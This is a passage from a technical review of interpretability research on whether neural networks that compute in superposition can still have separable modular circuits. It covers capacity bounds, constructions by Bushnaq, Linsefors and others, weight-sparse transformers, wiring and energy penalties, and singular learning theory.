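The errors come from neurons that also happen to be connected to other active features. They are small because few neurons have such connections, and a cut-off at 0.5 would almost always give the right answer. With 1,000 features, each neuron takes part in about 5,000 ANDs, and the network computes all 499,500 ANDs with a fiftieth of the neurons that the obvious method needs.

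The saving grows with the number of features, m. If the number of active features and the tolerated error stay fixed, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of m. Errors accumulate across the layers of a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues alternate between layers that compute and layers that only clean up errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network D neurons wide can then emulate a logic circuit with D^1.5 gates in each layer, or about a million gates for a width of 10,000.

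They also prove that a weighted sum of the neurons in a wide enough network with random weights can approximate any AND. Being able to read a function from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has a circuit for it. Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks likewise had directions that were predictive but unnecessary.

### The limit set by the parameters

Any design also needs a minimum number of bits in its parameters. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must compute a particular list of ANDs, chosen from all possible pairs. Different lists require different behaviour, so each list needs its own setting of the parameters. If the parameters hold B bits in total, they have at most 2^B settings, so 2^B must be at least the number of possible lists.

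Suppose the list has 10,000 ANDs, chosen from the 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features. Each choice takes almost 19 bits to specify, so the whole list takes about 189,000 bits. At eight bits per parameter, a network needs at least about 24,000 parameters to store the list, which is roughly the number of weights between two layers of 154 neurons each. This limit holds for any activation function or wiring, and Adler and Shavit prove a similar one for networks that sometimes make mistakes.

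In general, they show that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, and they design a network that comes close to this limit. A layer that only has to store features can hold exponentially many, so computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. The limit is consistent with the result for computing every AND at once, because that is a single fixed task, with no need to specify which ANDs to compute.

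An informal experiment suggests that training can use much of this capacity. Boris the Brave (2025), in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, trained a small network to memorise a random table of bits, which has no patterns. The network stored about two bits per parameter, spread across all its neurons, while the best design he found by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter.

Circuits that share neurons can fail together even if they are independent on almost every input. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses logic gates computed from features in superposition by one layer of threshold units, which output either 0 or 1. The gates read from the same dimensions, so a rare failure can affect many of them at once. For example, a network that averages five errors per input might get every gate right on 99.9% of inputs and 5,000 gates wrong on each of the rest.

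### Fitting many small networks into a large one

Logic gates are a narrow kind of computation, but Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea to small networks of any kind. They start with T small networks that do unrelated tasks and have n parameters each. They then combine these into one large network that can do all T tasks, provided that only k of the small networks receive a non-zero input at any one time. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of parameters that the large network needs is

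N ≈ kTn

Their networks have a residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds its results to, as in a language model. The construction gives each small network a random subspace of the large network's stream. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions is about 0.01, so the subspaces barely overlap even when there are too many for all of them to be exactly at right angles.

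The small networks also have too many neurons for each to have its own in the large network. When two active networks share a neuron, it receives conflicting inputs and gives the wrong output for both. The construction therefore copies each small neuron onto several large ones. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of the width, and is about nine for a width of 10,000. Although copying makes every large neuron serve even more small networks, most of a small neuron's copies will be right if few small networks are active, so the large network can recover the neuron's value by averaging over its copies.

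These two kinds of sharing cause two kinds of interference. Read-in interference occurs when activity in one network's subspace leaks into another network's inputs because the subspaces overlap. Read-out interference occurs when some copies of a neuron give the wrong value because another active network is using them. Averaging makes read-out interference negligible in a very wide network, so read-in interference sets the limit. Up to logarithmic factors, its size is proportional to √(kTn/N), and keeping it small gives the estimate of kTn parameters.

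Suppose a large network has 10,000 neurons per layer, each small network has 10, and ten small networks are active at a time. A layer has 100 million weights in the large network and 100 in a small one. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the estimate allows 100 million / (10 × 100) = 100,000 small networks. If each had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit.

### An error in the multi-layer calculation

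In 2025, Linsefors and Bushnaq reported that the calculation was wrong for networks with more than one layer. The weights of inactive circuits are still part of the large network, so noise from the active circuits leaks into the inactive ones in the first layer. In the next layer, the inactive circuits process this noise and pass it back to the active ones. Each inactive circuit contributes very little noise, but it adds up because there are so many of them.

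If nothing suppresses the noise, it grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, where d is the width of a small circuit and D is the width of the large network. In the example with 100,000 circuits, the factor is 10, so an error of 1% would become as large as the signal within two layers.

The repaired construction requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs. A negative bias can ensure this, as it did for small overlaps in the toy model of storage. Noise can then get through only on large neurons that an active circuit is using. Linsefors and Bushnaq also assign the copies so that no two small neurons share more than one large neuron, and they reshuffle the assignment at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

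With these changes, the noise in inactive circuits no longer accumulates from layer to layer. The noise in active circuits does, but only slowly. At layer l, its typical size is about

√((l − 1)kTd²/D²)

In the example, this already equals the signal at the second layer, so 100,000 circuits are too many even for the repaired version. Linsefors and Bushnaq also required every circuit to work on every permitted input, instead of only on average. This gives the corrected estimate

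T ≈ D²/(k²d²)

again up to logarithmic factors. The original estimate had k where this one has k². The table compares the estimates for a width of 10,000 and circuits of width 10, leaving out unknown constants. The last row keeps one of the logarithms, by requiring T log T, rather than T, to stay below D²/(k²d²).

| Method | Circuits that fit if ten are active | Circuits that fit if one is active |
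|---|---|---|
| Neurons of their own | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original estimate | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Corrected estimate | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Corrected estimate with log T | about 1,400 | about 88,000 |

The number of circuits still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a wide enough network can hold far more circuits if they share neurons than if each has its own. But at this width, with ten circuits active, the logarithm removes most of that advantage. The theory describes how capacity grows with width, and it is a poor guide to how many circuits a particular network can hold.

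### A test with rotating vectors

Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the construction by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer, but only when a separate on-off signal was on. They added this signal because a plain rotation responds to any input, however small, including noise when the circuit is inactive. Each circuit needed four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two to keep the signal close to 0 or 1.

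The main network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough to give 250 circuits neurons of their own, and Linsefors and Bushnaq fitted in 557. Each small neuron had six copies, so each large neuron served about 13 circuits. The researchers compared the results with always guessing the average vector. With one active circuit, the typical error was lower than the guess's for the first four of five rotations, and with two or three active circuits it was lower for the first three. The worst cases were less encouraging:

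| Active circuits | Rotations for which every circuit beat the guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The predictions were good while the errors were small. Once the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. This process, which Linsefors and Bushnaq call a "seizure", made the errors grow much faster than the theory predicted.

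They report that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, this allows at most 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same threshold held with 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing. So the test confirms the mechanism in a network that is too small to benefit much from it. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Gibson (2025) designed a different network that makes no errors when exactly one circuit is active.

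Language models can memorise a lot, which is puzzling if independent circuits use so much of a network's capacity. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that many memorised facts don't need independent circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the same neurons could handle both without keeping them apart. Recalling a fact may also take fewer layers than the test circuits had, so errors would have fewer layers in which to build up. They offer these ideas as speculation, but if they are right, a language model may contain fewer separate circuits than its range of abilities suggests.

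### Why premise 4 fails

In the repaired construction, the table of weights between two layers is a sum with one term for each circuit:

W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

Here U_t recovers circuit t's activations from the shared neurons, w_t contains the circuit's own weights, and E_t distributes the result over the shared neurons of the next layer. Subtracting circuit t's term removes that circuit and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the remaining circuits still work, with slightly less interference. Similarly, changing w_t changes only circuit t. Each circuit can therefore be removed or changed separately even though every neuron is part of several circuits, so premise 4 is false as a general claim.

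A researcher who removed neurons one at a time might conclude that the network had no separate parts. At the sizes used in the rotation test, deleting one neuron would remove one of six copies of a small neuron in each of about 13 circuits. Many circuits would get slightly worse, but none would stop working.

At those sizes, each circuit's term covers up to 576 of the layer's million weights, so the objector's point about single-weight mutations applies here too, though it doesn't apply to gradient descent. The construction guarantees that circuits are independent only while few of them are active. If an input activates too many, they disrupt each other and are no longer separate on that input.

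The number of circuits is also limited, because however they share neurons, together they can't need more information than the network's parameters can hold. This makes the weights a more promising place to look for separate circuits than the activations, where the number of overlapping features can be exponentially large. A mathematical construction shows that such circuits are possible, but not that training produces them, and the evidence so far comes mostly from very small networks.

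### A network that seemed to compute in superposition

Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed a toy model called "compressed computation". The network receives 100 inputs, most of them zero, and has to return the ReLU of each, but it has only 50 neurons. A simple strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy would give, which suggested that it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

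Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The original network passed its inputs through a fixed random embedding, which leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others. They showed that this was equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs together. The trained network gained its advantage by learning part of this unintended second term. With M set to zero, it no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term also reverted to the simple strategy's error when its training continued without that term. Even weights calculated from M alone, with no training, could beat the simple strategy on the mixed task.

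Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then got a network to share its neurons by training it to minimise the average fourth power of its errors instead of the usual average square. The fourth power favours moderate errors on every input over perfect answers on some and large errors on others. Suppose one network has errors of 0 and 1 on two inputs, and another has an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first network and 1.28 for the second, so the first is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so the second is better.

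When trained on squared error, their network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the simple strategy's. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. The combination identified the input, because when the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the largest output was always the one for the second input.

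This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a solution of this kind. Networks built from three numbers and a suitable hand-designed set of combinations had a loss only about 12% higher than the trained network's, so the researchers understand most of how it works. However, the task is very simple, and whether the network shared its neurons depended on the error measure. Every power above 2 that they tried gave similar results, but squared error produced dedicated neurons. Adler and Shavit report that a mechanism from their own construction also appeared in small networks trained by gradient descent, so training has found something that theorists predicted in at least one other case.

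### Networks in which every neuron serves every function

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. The networks usually had 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no apparent pattern in which inputs got which weight, and every neuron contributed to every output. By contrast, the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, of Adler and Shavit, and of Bushnaq and Mendel generally connect each neuron to only a small fraction of the inputs.

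The neurons fall into four groups according to the weights they give to inputs 1 and 2. The table shows each group's output when no other input is active and the bias is 0.05. The final column adds the outputs of the first and last groups, subtracts those of the middle two, and multiplies the result by 4.

| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 | Combined |
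|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination is 1 only when both inputs are active, as an AND requires. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each group. A different combination of the same four groups would compute another logical operation.

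Here the first layer is a single general-purpose mechanism, and the ANDs become separate only in the weights that read from it, so it is misleading to describe the network as 4,950 circuits sharing neurons. Deleting one AND's readout would leave the others intact, but no part of the first layer is specific to that AND. The network learned the same kind of solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing. The sharing may partly reflect the set-up, because the researcher gave the network a very large table of readout weights and penalised large weights.

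Training can also solve a task without needing superposition. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network has to recognise eight famous athletes by their first and last names, and reject mismatched names such as "Peyton Ruth". The paper's handcrafted solution uses six neurons. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and three neurons together identify each athlete. In a trained network of the same size, a couple of neurons worked this way, but others used a trick.

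The trick gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, such as +1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth". The scores of a famous pair cancel, and any mismatch leaves a remainder, which one of two neurons detects. This lets two neurons memorise any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one. Neither neuron is specific to one athlete, and deleting one would make the network accept many mismatched names. But changing the score of "Ruth" would make the network stop recognising Babe Ruth but not the other seven athletes. The memories are separate in the weights, though the network has no circuit for each athlete and does not represent which athlete it has recognised.

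### Why depth matters

These trained networks compute with only one layer of neurons, so they have no later layers where noise from inactive circuits can return. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect deeper networks to need sparser connections, because any neuron that passes on a circuit's signal also passes on noise. In a preliminary test by Linsefors, one-layer networks learned sparse connections between circuits and neurons only when she added noise to their inputs to imitate an earlier layer. If this result holds up, the dense solutions may be partly due to the networks being shallow, and each circuit in a language model may use only a small fraction of the model's neurons.

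Real networks would also need to suppress noise. Hänni and colleagues point to a follow-up study of GPT-2 Small in which small changes to the activations had little effect on the output. They call this weak evidence of error correction, since a network could ignore small changes for other reasons. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features. That would match the theory more closely, because a network that runs many circuits on shared neurons has to remove the false signals the circuits cause in each other while keeping the real ones.

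## Training pressures for sharing neurons and for separating functions

Independent circuits can share neurons in theory, but premise 1 of the objection is about which networks training favours. Training could favour both separate mechanisms and shared neurons, so more superposition does not necessarily mean less modularity. Whether it favours both depends largely on which functions a network needs at the same time and on how training penalises connections and activity.

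### Which features share a dimension

Elhage and colleagues made the features independent in most versions of their toy model, but they also trained versions with correlated or anti-correlated sets of features. The features in a correlated set are either all active or all inactive, as with the fur, ears and eyes of an animal. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two correlated pairs of features and two dimensions, training put the members of each pair at right angles, so they could not interfere. With two anti-correlated pairs, it put the members of each pair in opposite directions along one dimension. When three correlated pairs had to fit into two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up side by side. As the features became more common, the layer began to store only the sum of some pairs, and it did so for all three once each feature was active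 on more than about a quarter of inputs. When the layer stores only the sum, it can't distinguish the two features, so no method could remove one and keep the other.

Features therefore tend to share a dimension with features that the network uses at other times. When a network had three dimensions to represent two sets of three correlated features, training often ended with each feature pointing directly away from a feature in the other set.

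A larger model had two sets of ten correlated features and only ten dimensions. The ten directions within each set were almost at right angles, so features in the same set hardly interfered with one another. Elhage and colleagues call this a local orthogonal basis. This makes it hard to find modules made of directions, because each set's ten directions span the whole ten-dimensional layer, and deleting one set's subspace would delete the other set too. But the two sets are separate in the weights. Each feature has its own input, so setting the weights from one set's inputs to zero would turn off that set without affecting how the layer stores the other.

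### Why separate functions might share neurons

These results suggest that a modular environment could itself cause neurons to mix functions. Suppose function A needs two features, function B needs two others, and a layer has only two dimensions. Each function is used on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, and both of its features equal 1 when it is used. The layer has to store the four features as two opposite pairs. If both features in a pair are active, they cancel, and the network gets both wrong, for a squared error of 2.

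If each pair consists of two features from the same function, they cancel whenever that function is in use, and the average error is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If each pair has one feature from A and one from B, they cancel only when both functions are in use, and the average error is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The arrangement with the lowest average error therefore puts A and B on the same two dimensions, and its error is zero if the functions are never in use together.

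The layer in this example has no activation function, so nothing ties its features to particular neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to a layer of five neurons and trained it on ten features of decreasing importance. For each sparsity level they show, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the best.

| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several |
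|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 8% or less | 0 | 5 |

Making features rarer can by itself turn a layer of single-purpose neurons into a layer of mixed ones, even when the layer's task stays the same. Elhage and colleagues warn that this model barely needs its ReLU, which limits what it can show.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument requires functions that are seldom used together, whereas the selection argument requires separable ones. The retina task is separable because one half can change while the other stays the same, but the network has to check both halves on every input. In the calculation above, this corresponds to raising 5% to 100%, which gives both arrangements the same error, so sharing neurons between the halves would save nothing. A language model is a better candidate, since it seldom has to conjugate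 a French verb and close a Python bracket at the same time. But it uses some functions, such as keeping track of grammar, almost constantly, and mixing these with anything would cause a lot of interference.

The argument also assumes that the layer has fewer dimensions than features. If the layer had four dimensions, each feature could have its own, and the error would be zero. Incidental polysemanticity can occur without this shortage of dimensions, but its cause is not that sharing adds little error.

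The calculation also treats whole circuits as if they were stored features, so sharing neurons would do more harm than it implies unless the network suppressed the noise that inactive circuits pass on.

Finally, sharing neurons may do little harm on the current task but make the network harder to adapt when the task changes, and easy adaptation was supposed to be the advantage of modular networks. In gradient descent, the change to a weight is proportional to the activation of the neuron it leads from. Suppose functions A and B have separate inputs but share a hidden neuron, and training switches for a while to inputs that use only A. The weights from B's inputs don't change, because those inputs are zero. But the weights leading out of the shared neuron do change, because A is using it, and B depends on those weights too. The damage to B wouldn't show up in the current data, which uses only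 A.

If every batch of training data mixes examples of A and B, the errors on B correct this immediately. Ordinary language model training is closer to that case than to the alternating goals of the retina experiments. The pressures towards sharing and separation therefore conflict most when the network is trained on one function for a long time without the other, and they may hardly conflict when it is trained on both together.

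### Charging for connections

The penalty that training applies to weights partly determines whether it favours keeping functions on separate neurons. The two-signal network from earlier has eight weights of size 0.707 in its original axes and four weights of size 1 in the rotated axes, which give each signal its own neuron. The squares of the weights add up to 4 in both versions, so the usual L2 penalty (weight decay) is the same for both. The absolute sizes add up to 5.66 in the original version and 4 in the rotated one, so a penalty on absolute size (an L1 penalty) favours separate neurons.

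Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, strengthened this pressure by charging for the length of each connection. They gave every neuron a position in space and trained networks to minimise

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

where ℓ_pred is the ordinary prediction error, w is a weight, d is the distance between the neurons it connects, b is a bias, and y is the distance between layers. The distance d is y plus A times the sideways distance, and with A set to zero the method reduces to an L1 penalty. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections in place, so from time to time the method also swaps two neurons in a layer if that shortens the wiring. A swap moves each neuron's connections with it and so leaves the network's output unchanged.

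In one test, a network trained with the full penalty to calculate x_2² + sin(πx_4) and (x_1 + x_3)³, which have no inputs in common, split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. With an L1 penalty alone, the network became sparse but did not split cleanly, and its error was higher. When the outputs shared intermediate results, as with x_1², x_1² + x_2² and x_1² + x_2² + x_3², the network trained with the full penalty calculated each square once and reused it.

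Performance fell slightly on some tasks and more on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error rose by about a quarter on the two separate formulas, roughly eightfold on the shared squares and elevenfold on a formula with nested steps, but it stayed low in absolute terms. All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours.

However, separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, and it split into three parts that looked independent in the wiring diagram. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each part produced evidence about the same answer, and the network needed all three to answer reliably.

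### Training with almost all weights at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter limit to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread its signal over many others or take part in many computations.

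For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. A node here is a neuron or a single channel through which the model reads, writes or moves information. These sets of nodes, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error.

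The circuit that closes a quotation in code, for example, has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string ends. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine this circuit uses.

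Deleting the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. Together with the circuits' small size, this is good evidence that the models keep simple computations in small groups of nodes. It is weaker evidence of separate effects, because both tests measured only the task for which the researchers found the circuit. A double dissociation would also require performance on other tasks to survive the deletion. Some nodes, but not all, responded to one thing across all the training data. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes might be an advantage in itself, or that wider models would eliminate it.

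A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

For premise 1, these models show that the tasks don't force a network to entangle its computations, since sparse and dense models can reach the same prediction error. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense one, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Selection for performance favoured neither modular nor non-modular solutions in the retina experiments, but among these models, with a fixed computing budget, it would clearly favour the dense, entangled ones.

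That leaves open whether dense models contain the same mechanisms in a mixed form. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well, and they present both results as preliminary. If such maps worked across many tasks, they would be evidence that training had separated mechanisms in a network whose neurons look mixed.

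### Energy limits and the range of the inputs

Brains pay for activity as well as wiring, and their neurons can't fire at negative rates. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when these two limits give each variable its own neurons. In their model, a layer z stores some variables s, and has to allow a perfect reconstruction of them:

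z = W_in s + b_in, with z ≥ 0

s = W_out z + b_out

Among all the layers that meet these conditions, they look for the one with the lowest value of

average of |z|² + λ(|W_in|² + |W_out|²)

There are more neurons than variables, so variables don't have to share neurons. For a given signal strength, separate neurons always minimise the weight terms. Whether variables share neurons therefore depends on activity, particularly the biases, because each neuron needs a bias just large enough to keep its activity from going negative.

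For example, the two-signal layer can store a and b on separate neurons, or it can store (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If a and b are each 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, a neuron for a alone needs a bias of 1. A neuron for (a + b)/√2 needs a bias of √2, because a and b can both be −1. If one signal is always zero when the other is 1 or −1, the neuron for a still needs a bias of 1, but (a + b)/√2 never falls below −0.707, so a bias of 0.707 is enough.

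| Combinations of a and b that occur | Energy with separate neurons | Energy with mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

The signals are uncorrelated in both cases, but their extreme values can coincide in only one. This is why Dorrell and colleagues say that range matters more than independence.

Their exact condition applies to any dataset once each variable is shifted to have mean zero and, if necessary, flipped in sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The matrix F has the square of each variable's lowest value on its diagonal and minus the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The best layer gives each variable its own neurons if and only if the smallest convex shape containing the data points encloses the surface yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. In the example, this surface is a circle of radius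 1. The four points in the first row of the table form a square that encloses it, and the four in the second row form a diamond that doesn't. Neurons also separate whenever every combination of extreme values occurs, though this simpler condition isn't necessary.

This condition agrees with the selection argument about problems like the retina. If the pattern on the left doesn't restrict the pattern on the right, every combination can occur, and a network with these energy penalties should represent the two in separate locations, so the result also supports premise 2 for such networks.

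Functions that are seldom needed together don't necessarily share neurons, even when they can. Suppose two rare features, a and b, are each 0 or 1 and never active together. A neuron that stores a + b uses the same energy as two separate neurons, since (a + b)² equals a² + b² when at least one of the features is zero. The weight terms then favour separate neurons. Rare joint use lets features like these share a neuron with no extra energy, but by itself it creates no pressure to share.

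Dorrell and colleagues tested their prediction in networks that the theory doesn't strictly cover. One network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred, the hidden layer kept the two answers on separate neurons, but only with a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights. Leaving out the corner combinations made the neurons mix the two answers, but leaving out combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that preserved the full range also caused less mixing than leaving out the corners did.

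They propose the same explanation for a puzzle about the entorhinal cortex, a brain region with neurons that track an animal's position. In one experiment with rewards, these neurons tracked only position, but in another they came to track both position and reward. The second experiment used fixed reward sites, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. In simulated networks, separate neurons tracked position and reward as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but individual neurons combined the two once every room had fixed reward sites.

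This may apply less to large artificial networks, for two reasons. First, the theory assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives a rare data point as much influence as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues tried four combinations, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. With a high penalty on errors, the neurons stayed separate, but with a lower one, the network ignored the rare combination and mixed its neurons. A language model is trained on very few of the possible combinations of topics, styles and languages, and errors on the rarest add little to its loss. Second, ordinary training has no explicit penalty on activity, and in the pixel task the separation depended on the added constraints.

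A simulation in the same work gives a reason to be careful about premise 3. The network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and every neuron followed one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would have classed the neurons that followed the third as mixed.

### Do modular networks occupy broader regions?

All these pressures come from added penalties. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that training may favour modular networks even without these penalties, because more settings of the weights produce a modular network than an otherwise similar entangled one.

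The argument uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, a network has N parameters, N_free of them can change without any effect, and

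λ = (N − N_free)/2

When ε is 0.0001, each extra free parameter makes the region about 100 times larger, ignoring constant factors. The theory predicts that learning is biased towards solutions with a low λ. Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ the effective parameter count.

Two free directions don't always give two free parameters. With three weights and a loss of w_1², the other two weights can take any values at once. If the loss is w_1²w_2², either weight can move away from zero while the other stays there, but moving both raises the loss. The points with zero loss then form a cross instead of a plane, so the two free directions count as only one free parameter.

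Suppose a network consists of two modules with no connections between them. A change that preserves the first module's output can't affect whether a change to the second is free, so the network's total freedom is the sum of theirs. If the second module reads some values from the first, a change to the first is guaranteed to remain free only if it also preserves those values. More connections between modules therefore tend to mean less freedom and a smaller region.

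Bushnaq and colleagues also estimate how the strength of a connection matters. If a connection of strength 1 removes γ free parameters, then one of strength w removes

γ(1 − 2 log w/log ε)

With ε at 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 removes half of γ, and one of strength 0.01 removes nothing. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore remove as much of γ as one of strength 1. On this estimate, the bias favours a few strong connections between modules over many moderate ones, which is the pattern that sparse interaction describes. The estimate assumes the connections act independently, and Bushnaq and colleagues offer it as a rough starting point.

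The weakest step is the treatment of connections between modules. The calculation holds these weights fixed and counts the freedom inside each module, but in an ordinary layer the weights between modules exist and have to stay near zero. If a layer of 100 neurons feeds another of 100, and each has two modules of 50, then 5,000 of the 10,000 weights run between modules. Changing any one of these would usually change the output, so each is as constrained as a weight in use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out the effect of varying these weights, and so can't conclude that more modular networks reliably have a lower effective parameter count. Non-modular solutions may also be far more numerous. Bushnaq and colleagues add that they know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an offsetting advantage.

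The theory also differs from actual training. It describes an idealised learner that weighs every setting of the parameters, in the limit of unlimited data. Bushnaq and colleagues adapt it by comparing each network with its own behaviour and tolerating small differences, but how large a difference to tolerate remains an open question. Any advantage in volume must also be weighed against performance, since a network that could lower its loss by sharing neurons might do so even if this left it in a narrower region.

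The argument assigns each direction in activation space to one of two modules. A direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so the modules need not be made of neurons. In the two-signal network, rotating the hidden axes also rotates the space of weights. This leaves volumes unchanged, so the separated and mixed versions lie in equally broad regions. In layers without an activation function, this pressure therefore does not favor putting the modules in separate neurons.

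A ReLU makes neurons matter somewhat more. If a group of neurons always switch on and off together, one can mix their signals in many ways and undo the mixing in the next layer. Ignoring overlaps with other sources of freedom, a group of n such neurons provides n² free parameters. Four neurons therefore provide four free parameters if they all switch at different times, eight if they form two synchronised pairs, and 16 if they all switch together. This could favour groups of neurons that are active on the same inputs, while leaving the neurons within each group free to mix.

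The argument from broad regions is harder to apply to superposition. In the layer with two sets of ten features and ten dimensions, every direction serves both sets, so one cannot assign any direction to just one set. To apply the argument, one would have to define modules by their contributions to the weights and then count free directions again. Bushnaq and colleagues identify one pressure against using all of a layer's dimensions. Each dimension that the activations leave unused frees all the weights leading out of it, which is 1,000 weights if the next layer has 1,000 neurons. A network in superposition uses all its dimensions, so it loses that freedom. The bias towards broad regions may therefore favour both fewer features and less interaction between modules, but it does not determine how a network that needs many features should arrange them.

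### What a wider network does with the room

Even if a shortage of dimensions causes sharing, the toy model suggests that widening a network reduces sharing only once all the features fit. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored, as long as there were many more features than dimensions. If features are stored in opposite pairs, two per dimension, then 30 dimensions hold 60 features and 60 dimensions hold 120, with just as much sharing. All 400 would fit in 200 dimensions, and only beyond that could extra width start to give features their own dimensions. Language probably has so many rare features worth storing that a language model might never reach that point.

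Width has a different effect when the number of connections stays the same. Gao and colleagues made their sparse models wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed, and both prediction and interpretability improved. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and the model can use the extra neurons to separate computations. It can also do more with the same number of weights, because the choice of which weights are non-zero carries information. In an ordinary network, doubling the width quadruples the number of weights between two layers, so connections increase faster than neurons.

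Widening a network wouldn't remove all sharing of neurons, since incidental polysemanticity and the dense solutions that Newgas found both occur when a network has more neurons than it needs. Without penalties on connections or activity, training a wide network may not undo mixing that does no harm. Polysemantic neurons in a very wide network would therefore be poor evidence either that it had too few neurons or that training had failed to separate the functions.

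### An experiment that would separate the pressures

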